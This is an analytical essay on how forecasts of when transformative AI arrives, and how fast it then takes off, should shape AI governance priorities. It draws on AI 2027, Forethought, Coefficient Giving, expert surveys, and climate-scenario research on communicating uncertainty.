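The field's three practices differ in usefulness here. The AI Futures Project publishes very detailed probabilities, but a reader with firm views can supply that part of the formula without help. The reader is much less likely to know what an inspectorate would achieve if it opened two years late. Barnett and Scher's table of questions by scenario supplies rough conditional values. If its columns were arrival dates, a reader who disagreed with Barnett and Scher about timing could re-rank the questions in an afternoon. An agenda with neither dates nor scenarios leaves the reader to guess both the probabilities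 and the conditional values.

### Adding takeoff speed

Arrival before 2032 could lead to very different events depending on how fast AI improves afterwards, so each of the two scenarios needs splitting.

| Conditional value | Before 2032, fast takeoff | Before 2032, slow takeoff | Later, fast takeoff | Later, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Emergency protocol | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

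These values average to the earlier ones if a fast takeoff has a 50% chance before 2032 and a 25% chance later. Someone certain of a fast takeoff should fund the protocol whatever the date, because it is worth more in both fast-takeoff columns. Someone certain of a slow takeoff should fund the inspectorate unless *p* is above 0.83.

Beliefs about takeoff can therefore reverse the rankings that the author's and reader's timelines alone would suggest. If the author at 0.7 is certain that takeoff will be slow, the inspectorate scores higher, 5 to 3.4. If the reader at 0.3 is certain that it will be fast, the protocol scores higher, 6.6 to 2.8.

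As Cotra pointed out, the two premises also tend to be correlated. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor give two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AI arrives later. First, software, chip design and chip production could each drive their own feedback loop, and AI will probably automate the faster loops first. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to find, automated research will arrive later and growth after it will be slower. A reader who changes the assumed date should therefore change the assumed speed too. In the example, lowering *p* from 0.7 to 0.3 also lowers the overall chance of a fast takeoff, from about 43% to 33%.

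### Is it too late to write a book?

Toby Ord, whose median for transformative AI is 2038, made a calculation of this kind for Forethought. After finishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there wasn't time for another. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, including planning, getting a publishing deal, writing, and a year or more for readers to take it up. But he sees only a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. Even if the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value is still 80% of what it would be if he ignored AI.

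The calculation uses simple conditional values, which are probably a little too high, because a book that takes effect in year five doesn't have its full value if the world changes in year six. The result also depends on the forecast. Kokotajlo's distribution, for a somewhat different milestone, had its median in 2030, which would leave the book with less than half its value.

Ord adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable if it is done now. He thinks this effect is sometimes larger than the effect of arriving too late. Suppose it doubles the value of a quick project. The book would then have to be 2.5 times as good as the quick project to be worth choosing, rather than the 1.25 times that lateness alone requires.

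He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for timelines. It often remains the best because it can easily be several times better than the second best. He concludes that people working on AI probably underrate slow projects. But his guess also implies that timelines change the choice in the other half of cases, which is far too often for funders of slow projects to ignore them.

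### Estimates of conditional value

Few people have tried to put numbers on how much more their work would achieve under one timeline than another. MacAskill and Taylor, who call this quantity leverage, estimated it for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

They mainly argue that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. If a handful of people might seize power in 2027 even if the AI didn't, then averting an AI takeover that year saves a worse future. They each estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, leaving people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of collective judgment. Multiplying the four gives a rough value for the future if AI doesn't take over.

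| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Only the ratios between the estimates for different dates affect which date to aim work at, so it hardly matters that Taylor is far more hopeful than MacAskill at every date. The future is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Someone who thinks the two dates equally likely should aim their work at 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more in 2027 than in 2035, or 54% more on MacAskill's figures. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely would need to reduce it by about 2.6 times as much in 2027, or 3.1 times on MacAskill's figures.

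MacAskill and Taylor say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the short timeline first. The table also seems to contain an error, since Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to almost 0.16. Using that figure reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the order.

Their qualitative advice is better supported, and it varies by audience. They think experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once should concentrate on short timelines. Funders concerned with takeover should focus closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to train staff or build organisations. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, should tentatively focus on 2045. So a researcher and a funder with identical forecasts could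 rank the same projects differently, and an agenda written for one may mislead the other.

*Timelines to what?*, a post on the blog of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculates in several ways whether someone should take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year afterwards, through 2036. Treating the median date, the end of 2033, as a deadline makes the choice a tie, because seven years of ordinary work equals five years at 1.4 times the impact. Using a distribution over years instead of the median makes the degree slightly better.

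The post then turns to when the most important decisions about AI will be made, which may be years before or after any milestone. Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts it uses, gives a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031. But he assigns only 15% of the importance of decisions to the years before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. With those weights, the degree scores 63 (1.4 times 45) and starting work now scores 60.

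Finally, the post multiplies the value of work before 2029 by three, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is easier to see which companies and officials matter. Starting now then scores 90, while the degree still scores 63. According to the post, this multiplier could be totally wrong, since it comes from a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey. But the ranking flips at any multiplier above 1.2, so the threefold figure could be far too high without changing the answer. Readers can work this out only because the post gives all the weights. They can also see that a better estimate of how much early work matters would have helped more than more precise forecasts of AI capabilities.

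### Different strategies before and after 2030

A forum post from late 2022 examined governance strategies one at a time to see whether each looked better if AGI came before or after 2030. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists it among the relevant past work.

The author argued that if AGI came before 2030, one of the companies already trying to build it would probably succeed (85%), and national policy probably wouldn't have strong positive effects in time (70%). This favoured working directly with AI companies and recruiting senior researchers, while being wary of large coordination efforts. If AGI came later, governments would probably be in the race to build it (80%), and China would be more likely to lead than under the short timeline (85%). This favoured training students, building a safety community in China and working with national governments.

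Most of the percentages can't be used in the expected-value formula. For example, the author was 80% confident that building a Chinese safety community was more promising under the longer timeline, but that figure doesn't show how much more promising it was. A strategy that is certainly 5% better after 2030 would get a higher percentage than one that is probably ten times better.

Several commenters thought the post overconfident. One objected to having "a timeline" at all, given how uncertain everyone should be. This commenter argued that moving the median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points, so people with different medians shouldn't usually have different strategies. They worried most about the post's advice to accept riskier strategies if time is short.

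Adding a third project to the two-project example shows why that worry is reasonable. The new project is a publicity campaign worth 8 if transformative AI comes before 2032 but −6 if it comes later, because by then the campaigners have lost the trust of officials they need. The campaign is the best option in the early scenario, but it beats the protocol only if *p* is above 0.82. Someone who gives the early scenario a 70% chance should therefore turn it down, but would run it if they treated their median as a fact.

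The author agreed that funders should hedge and said they would like to see funding for work that would be useful if timelines are long, though their own timelines were fairly short. But they thought people in AI governance were too cautious on the whole, and wrote the post partly to correct that.

Rankings matter less to large funders because they can hedge. A foundation with enough money can pay for both the inspectorate and the protocol, and the first million dollars spent on either will probably do more good than the tenth. Its view of timelines then affects how it divides the money. A small funder with one grant to make, or a researcher with one career, has to choose between them.

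Other commenters disputed the post's conditional values more than its dates. One thought governments would matter in the period just before AGI unless takeoff lasted only weeks. The same commenter pointed out that safety features built into chips need years to be developed, win government backing and spread through the world's stock of hardware, so much of this work would come too late under a short timeline. Another doubted that companies would adopt expensive safety measures unless a powerful state required them to. If so, corporate governance would depend on the national policy that the post had judged less valuable.

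Delaney also rates government work more highly than the 2022 post does. He thinks American policy work matters on almost every timeline, while work inside AI companies can be useful on very short ones and work on Chinese domestic policy matters more on medium and long ones. He finds the reasons to plan for early arrival somewhat stronger and suggests aiming at roughly the 30th percentile of one's distribution for when AI will arrive. One of his reasons is that people can switch from short-term to long-term plans if AI turns out to be slow, but can't easily switch the other way. He makes an exception for work like community building, which takes many consecutive years and can't be rushed at the end. The inspectorate is another exception, because if a funder waits until 2030 to see whether there is time to set it up, it won't open until 2036.

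A reader told Delaney that his list still left people to work out which projects to prioritise, and proposed a table with projects as rows, arrival dates as columns and a rating of high, medium or low in each cell. Even such coarse ratings would show which projects do well whatever the arrival date. An author most needs to discuss timing for the projects whose ratings change with the date.

### Do researchers' timelines predict their priorities?

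If timelines change which work is best, people who expect AI at different times should want different work. Surveys have collected views on both timelines and preferred work for years, but few results show how the two are related.

The best-designed attempt to answer this question is now old. In October and November 2022, Max Räuker and Michael Aird ran Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned. They invited 229 people they thought knowledgeable about AI governance and received 107 responses (47%). Respondents rated how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals and said when they expected transformative AI, which is the data needed to test whether timelines predict priorities. They also described their overall plan for managing transformative AI and estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe.

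The public announcement from March 2023, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, contains no results. Räuker and Aird put those in a separate folder, which was at first available only on request, and asked readers to follow a policy on what they could share. So the survey has done little to settle the question in public. Its list of goals is also dated. One of its authors commented on the announcement that the survey came before ChatGPT and other events that opened new opportunities for policy, and that later readers might notice odd omissions.

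GovAI's 2023 *New Survey* had a better response rate, with replies from 51 of 92 experts. It found broad agreement on many safety practices for companies trying to build AGI. But agreeing that a company should adopt a practice is much easier than choosing which work to fund first.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, but not governance research. They invited 515 researchers to rate any of 105 areas they knew well, and 53 replied. Respondents scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, and an area's "promise" was the product of its two average scores. An area was tractable if an extra $10 million over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

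That definition works much like a timeline premise, because an area that needs eight years of steady work scores badly however much good it would do. Access control and interface hardening, which keeps unauthorised people and programs away from AI systems, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, giving it a promise score of about 13. The top-ranked area, predicting which abilities appear as models grow, scored just over 21. If a longer and larger programme raised the tractability of access control to 4.5, access control would rank first. Very few people rated each area, three or four in these two cases, so the exact order means little. O'Brien and colleagues do recognise the effect of the horizon, and they give funders separate advice for the next two years and for years two to five. They place evaluations of dangerous capabilities in the first period, and securing supply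 chains and computing infrastructure in the second.

Some surveys report AGI timelines and opinions about AI separately. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess was AGI by 2032, and 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Readers can't tell from these two figures whether the respondents who expected AGI soonest were also the most worried about escalation.

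The most direct evidence comes from February 2026, when 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety said when they expected AGI and where they wanted more resources. They defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. Those who gave 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for work to prevent misaligned AI from taking over, while those who gave a later date leaned substantially towards fewer. These differences offset each other, so the average for the whole group was close to neutral.

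This fits MacAskill and Taylor's argument that takeover work is most valuable on shorter timelines and other ways of improving the future on longer ones. It doesn't prove that respondents' timelines caused their preferences. People with short timelines also tended to see more existential risk, although that correlation was weak (−0.25). Someone who thinks alignment is going well might both expect less danger and want to move money elsewhere. Critics also noted that the organisers chose attendees partly for their shared outlook, and that the question was ambiguous, since some people may have imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one. No respondent gave a date after 2045, so the survey can't show what someone who expects AGI in 2060 would fund.

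A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking each person to rank the same projects twice, first supposing that transformative AI arrives in 2029 and then that it arrives in 2045. The difference between the two rankings would show how much the date affects that person's priorities, regardless of when they expect transformative AI to arrive.

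## Do readers understand and trust a stated premise?

A funder can use an agenda's probabilities to re-rank its projects only if it reads them as the authors meant them. Suppose the inspectorate's authors put the chance of transformative AI before 2032 at 70% but write only that it is "likely". At 70%, the emergency protocol is the better project. A funder who takes "likely" to mean 55% will choose the inspectorate without noticing that it disagrees with the authors.

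A reader may also understand a forecast and think less of the author for making it. Readers could find an exact date reckless, or a range of 3 to 100 years uninformative. If this happened often, authors would have a reason to leave out forecasts even when including them would help funders make better decisions. The closest evidence comes from experiments on climate reports, official statistics and national security, and from the history of two famous scenarios.

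### How people read "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a fixed scale for its probability words. "Likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Their answers differed from the scale even when they could consult it.

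*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, putting "very likely" below 90% and "very unlikely" above 10%. When the sentence gave the numerical range beside the term, readers distinguished the terms better and their estimates moved closer to the intended meaning, though some misreading remained.

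Unlike the IPCC, AI governance has no agreed scale for words like "likely". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls parity "likely" within two decades, and Negele tells European leaders that "AGI may be near". If readers treat these words as they treat the IPCC's, they will read a confident forecast as closer to 50% than intended. They may also overestimate small probabilities, which could do more harm. If an author thinks a fast takeoff has a 3% chance and calls it "very unlikely", a funder may prepare for a 15% chance.

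A reader of the AI Futures Project suggested that it adopt "words of estimative probability", the fixed vocabularies that intelligence analysts use. The climate experiments suggest that a vocabulary defined on another page would help little and the number needs to be in the sentence itself. But those experiments tested statements about whether something is true or will happen, whereas a timeline forecast spreads probability over many years, so people who read "70%" correctly may still misread a median.

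### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some experts and journalists worry that audiences will stop trusting a figure once someone admits it might be wrong. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. They read news-style texts on subjects including climate change and immigration. Some versions gave only a figure, while others added a numerical range or a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain.

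Adding a numerical range reduced trust only slightly. People's existing beliefs about a subject affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. By analogy, an official who thinks AGI is a marketing term will probably distrust any forecast of it, but adding an interval should reduce their trust only slightly further.

Verbal warnings about uncertainty reduced trust more in a 2023 follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In both of its studies, saying that uncertainty existed without giving its size reduced trust in the information more than a numerical range did. Trust in the source fell only in the first study. One possible reason for the lower trust is ambiguity aversion, the preference for a risk of known size over one of unknown size. The paper advises against replacing a range with a general remark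 such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

Many AI agendas give vague warnings such as "timelines are uncertain," which don't tell readers whether the author means five years either way or fifty. The evidence here suggests that authors would seem more trustworthy if they gave the interval.

However, the evidence is weaker for forecasts than for statistics. A national statistics office can usually give a narrow range for unemployment because it has counted or sampled people. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI covers almost a century. Writing for Forethought, he imagines a smart policymaker looking at Kokotajlo's similarly wide distribution and concluding that the forecaster has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks that is a pretty good summary. Experiments with narrow ranges can't show whether a policymaker who reached that conclusion would admire the honesty or stop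 listening.

Forecasters also run a greater risk than statisticians that an outcome they called unlikely will happen in public. In *When unlikely outcomes occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2019), participants saw an expert describe an outcome as unlikely, in words, in numbers or in both, and then learned that it had occurred. The expert lost the least credibility when the prediction was purely numerical, whether a single figure or a range. This is probably because people take "20%" to mean that the outcome will happen one time in five, while many take "unlikely" to mean that it won't happen.

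The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to what METR then measured in November. This finding should be only a little comfort to the project, because 4% is one in twenty-five and the fictional experts in such experiments don't have a model that readers can blame.

Officials may react differently from the general public, and *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) studied national security professionals. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more interested in gathering further information. This contradicts a common fear in their field that precise-looking numbers make decision-makers rash. A funder who reacted the same way would ask more questions before funding a research agenda.

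The same professionals became more overconfident when they had to put numbers on their own judgments, and those who estimated poorly became the most overconfident. This is a problem for scenario authors who leave out probabilities and tell readers to supply their own. The official with an afternoon to read five scenarios would be doing the task that people in the experiments did badly, without seeing the authors' better-informed estimates.

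### The date in AI 2027

Accurate summaries of the same forecast can give dates that are years apart. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 47% later or never. The most likely single year is 2027, even though the forecast gives an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year, and the median is 2030. A journalist who reports only one year could choose either 2027 or 2030 without making anything up.

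*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has one of these summaries in its title. A footnote to a later statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, gives the authors' medians for strong AGI at the time: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Thomas Larsen. So none of the three thought strong AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2027.

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the AI 2027 scenario as a story, openly qualified its date when he launched it on his blog. His post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In it, he asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered, "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were writing, but they kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading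 it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things would move faster in only about a fifth of possible futures.

People who went straight to the scenario's website got a different impression. There, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story "our best guess" and said their goal was predictive accuracy. They mentioned uncertainty several times, but they didn't add an explanatory note to the introduction until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The note said that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

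One critic found it disingenuous to set a forecast in the year its author considered most likely when the author's median was later. Lifland replied that the choice was fine if the year fell between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. He added that Kokotajlo had the final say on dates because the scenario was meant to represent one person's view, not a compromise. He conceded that he could reasonably have pushed for a year between their two estimates. His defence is partly sound, but the disclosure it depends on was mostly in a blog post that many readers of the scenario never saw.

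Readers could misjudge the likelihood of the story's other details as well as its dates. On the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the team tried to choose the most likely option for big questions such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, then had to fill in details that it knew were unlikely. He recalled that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems adopt in the story. Even a story that follows the most likely option at every step can be unlikely as a whole. If five independent steps each have a 60% chance of going as written, the chance that all five do is about 8%.

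The authors also shared a graph on Twitter that did not closely represent their timelines model's typical path to superhuman coding in March 2027. They acknowledged the mistake and apologised after a critic examined the model. Most people who see a graph on social media can't check it against the model's output, as an expert could.

### How long was the delay?

The group published a new model at the end of 2025, and in January newspapers reported that the forecast had moved later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began by saying Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". On 7 January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) carried the line "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". By then, the note about most likely years and medians had been on the scenario's website for about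 six weeks.

Kokotajlo's forecast had in fact moved later, but by how much depends on which summary a reader compares. The figures below are for AGI.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year with most likely year | 2027 | 2028 | About 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | End of 2030 | 2–3 years |
| Old most likely year with new median | 2027 | End of 2030 | 3–4 years |

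Only the first two rows compare estimates of the same kind. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old most likely year with a date from the new model that is closer to a median. The same four newspapers had attributed the default date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's estimates. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc had also implied that the group was originally confident about 2027.

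The group accepted some of the blame. It called the comparison "wrong, but tricky", because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. After the headlines had appeared, it made two good changes. It set the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates by default, and it published a table that separates most likely years, medians and raw model outputs.

A longer record would also have shown that Kokotajlo's delay from 2028 to 2030 was small compared with his earlier changes. His public estimate in 2018 implied a median of roughly 2070, which fell to about 2050 in early 2020, to 2030 later that year and to 2027 by the end of 2022. A reader who learned only of the delay might conclude that AGI always stays a few years away in his forecasts, when his median had moved about forty years earlier over seven years.

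According to the Marketing AI Institute, some sceptics claimed victory after the change, and the critic Gary Marcus lamented that the United States was building national policy around a flawed timeline. They had a point about speed, since Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves found that progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario. But moving the median later doesn't refute the original forecast, which had always put most of its probability after 2027. The sceptics would have needed to publish their own probability for 2027 to settle who had been right.

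### Back to 2027

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved about a year and a half earlier, and he and his colleagues wrote, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The group's dates moved earlier again in November. In a post titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

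Someone who followed only the headlines would have seen the group predict 2027, postpone it and then reinstate it within twenty months. In the group's probability distributions, 2027 remained a serious possibility throughout, though its probability fell and then rose. Both accounts are accurate, but people who saw only the headlines have more reason to think the forecasters are guessing.

On 19 November, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'I was seriously wrong'*, published on the military news site Defense One, that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This wording is defensible and more careful than the January headlines, but it gives only the early end of the range, so readers can't tell whether the chance of arrival next year is 5% or 50%.

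Even specialists shorten forecasts this way. Tadepalli reports in full that the group gives AI that beats top experts at nearly everything a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. He then sums up: "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." His summary turns a range centred on 50% into a flat prediction, although he had read the forecast closely and went on to criticise it on its merits. Authors can't prevent this, but they can write the short version themselves, such as "about as likely as not by the end of 2027", which would fit in most headlines.

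Naming a year can attract attention that a table of percentiles would not. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, and that it had attracted wide attention among AI researchers and in the media. Nobody can tell how much of this attention came from the title, since the scenario also had well-known authors and a dramatic plot. A research group writing for a dozen funders doesn't need this attention and can use a less striking title.

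The group's next essay, *AI 2040*, may cause a new misunderstanding. According to Axios, it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Because the year in the title *AI 2027* was when the group thought superintelligence might come, a casual reader could easily conclude that the group has postponed its forecast by thirteen years.

### Opposed premises, shared proposals

Naming a date doesn't necessarily drive away everyone who disagrees with it. The 2025 Asterisk statement doesn't leave the dates out, yet its authors include people with opposite timelines: Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen on one side, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on the other. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

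The statement came out of the July 2025 CSET workshop that Toner and colleagues later wrote up. Members of the two camps spent two days there looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought the group together and wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views.

They first defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI arrives, both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They expect that when AI takes over one part of research, something else will become the bottleneck, and that the economy will adopt AI gradually. Both sides also accept that strong AGI within the next decade would be far from normal,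 and for Kapoor and Narayanan it would mean that their framework had failed.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with *AI 2027* about whether such a system can be developed in a laboratory. They think building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the speed of progress, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. *AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, and its authors gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033.

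With all this in the open, the two sides still agreed on a list of policies:

- Governments should require frontier AI developers to be transparent about their safety measures, with independent audits during and after training.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and independent safety researchers need legal safe harbours.
- Governments should hire people who can track AI development and evaluate models.
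- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which both sides think would be dangerous.

Unlike the parties to Stix and Maas's incompletely theorized agreements, each side gave its reasons, so a funder can see what would happen to the agreement if one side changed its mind. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, but they acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if companies build such AI.

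At least one reader understood the dispute well enough to summarize it briefly in a comment. One camp, the reader wrote, sees the main bottleneck inside AI systems, in their ability to reason, code and do research, while the other sees it outside them, in adoption and feedback from the real world. The reader then asked each side what evidence in the next two or three years would change its mind. One comment from an attentive reader is weak evidence that readers in general understand stated premises, but funders ought to ask this kind of question, and few people could have asked it if the text had not stated its premises.

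One of the shared forecasts now looks weaker. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave a very similar milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so some of them presumably now expect strong AGI before 2029. The shared policies still make sense because none of them relied on this forecast, and audits and whistleblower protection are worth having whether strong AGI comes in 2027 or never.

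The list also includes only what both premises support. It omits the industry-wide pause that the AI Futures Project now calls urgent, which would make little sense to someone who expects fifty more years of human advantage. The list doesn't rank its items either. Both sides want governments to invest in alignment research, for example, but they might divide a budget very differently, because *AI 2027* treats solving alignment as essential for strong AGI, while Kapoor and Narayanan see it as one of several things that would help.

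### How an extreme became the default

Climate researchers have had a similar problem for longer. RCP8.5 is one of four greenhouse gas pathways that modellers prepared around 2010 to give research groups common inputs for their simulations. It assumes high emissions throughout the century. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) wrote that its creators had meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, but that researchers, policymakers and journalists had widely treated it as the probable result of taking no new action.

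The RCP8.5 emissions scenario leads to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, while Hausfather and Peters estimate about 3°C under existing policies. To reach the higher figure, the world would have to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to label the scenario as an unlikely worst case and to run more plausible ones beside it. They also worried that exaggerating the likely damage could make people give up on cutting emissions.

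Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) disagreed in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of the scenario, and argued that it remained the best match through mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that this agreement depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions had begun to fall below the scenario. By 2021 the IPCC considered the likelihood of such high-emission scenarios low, citing developments in the energy sector.

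Both sides of that exchange saw some use for RCP8.5. An extreme input makes the effects of warming easier to detect in a simulation, and it can be worth preparing for an unlikely disaster. The problems began when people who needed a default scenario adopted it from the energy modellers who built it, without knowing how it had been made. AI scenarios could be misused in the same way. A ministry that wants to test its emergency plans against a fast takeoff may pick *AI 2027* because it is vivid and detailed. Another department may then copy that choice into a budget forecast, where nobody remembers that the scenario was meant to show faster AI progress than most futures would bring.

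However, judgments about a scenario's plausibility can change faster in AI than in climate research. RCP8.5 lost plausibility over about a decade, and annual energy statistics showed the change. *AI 2027* looked too fast in January 2026 and, on one measure, too slow that November. An AI agenda that borrows a scenario therefore needs to include the date, to the month if possible, when its authors judged the scenario plausible.

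### Should scenario authors give the odds?

Climate researchers disagreed about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios long before the argument about RCP8.5. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that policymakers need probabilities to decide how much to spend on avoiding a danger. He argued that if experts didn't supply them, users would make up their own, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely.

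If readers treat every scenario as equally likely, the odds they infer depend on how many scenarios the researchers wrote. Two of RAND's eight AGI scenarios end with somebody halting AGI, so a reader who weights all eight equally gives a halt a 25% chance. That figure comes from RAND's choice to combine four outcomes with two kinds of competition. If the researchers had split one of the other outcomes into two, the same reader would have given a halt a 20% chance, with no new evidence about AI.

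Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that probability doesn't carry over from the natural sciences to social questions in the way he wanted. Scientists can measure some physical quantities repeatedly, but the century's economic and political history will happen only once. People also respond to forecasts, and their emissions depend on what they decide.

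Their last point applies fully to AI policy, because a Halt is a choice as well as an outcome. It applies much less to whether a software feedback loop can sustain itself, which depends mostly on algorithms, chips and how hard it is to find new ideas. An author could reasonably refuse to give odds on a treaty but still give them on the feedback loop. Most of what a funder needs to know about takeoff involves questions like the one about the feedback loop.

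Two decades later, climate researchers have moved towards a compromise. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren et al., 2025) sets out the emissions scenarios for the next round of climate models. The highest is below the old extreme, which cheaper renewable energy and existing climate policies had made implausible. The scenarios don't have numerical probabilities. Users can now be fairly sure that every scenario is possible, but someone deciding whether a flood barrier is worth its cost still has to find the probabilities elsewhere.

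Climate modellers can at least separate what governments choose from how the atmosphere responds, and AI forecasters have begun to do something similar. The AI Futures Project conditions its forecasts on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, much as an emissions baseline assumes no new climate policy. The group considers this more informative than guessing how much governments will slow development, and it is right in the case of a funder deciding whether to support a slowdown.

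The condition also makes the forecast easy to misquote. If governments impose a pause next spring and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will not have been wrong, because it applied only if there was no pause. Critics will probably still count it as a failure unless the words "if nobody slows it down" were in the same sentence as the date.

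## Reporting rules used by funders and in other fields

Authors can keep a forecast's conditions with it by printing them beside the date, but few funders or journals ask them to. A funder could ask every applicant the same questions, much as medical journals give authors a checklist for reporting drug trials. However, one form may not suit every text in AI governance. A paper on logins for AI agents and a plan for a worldwide off switch rest on very different assumptions, so a form that fits one may produce uninformative answers for the other.

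### The reasoning transparency guide

The closest thing the field has to a general rule came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that later renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In a guide to "reasoning transparency", Muehlhauser (2017) starts from the question he thinks readers bring to any analysis, which is how far it should change their minds. He doesn't explain why a foundation in particular needs an answer, but presumably it is because grantmakers often have to make funding decisions based on documents by people they have never met, about subjects they haven't studied.

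He mainly asks authors to open with a summary that links to the fuller arguments, show which considerations matter most to their conclusions, and indicate how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. The support can be weak if the author admits it. The kinds he accepts range from a careful reading of studies to a source the author can no longer remember, and he recommends phrases that are rare in scientific papers, such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)".

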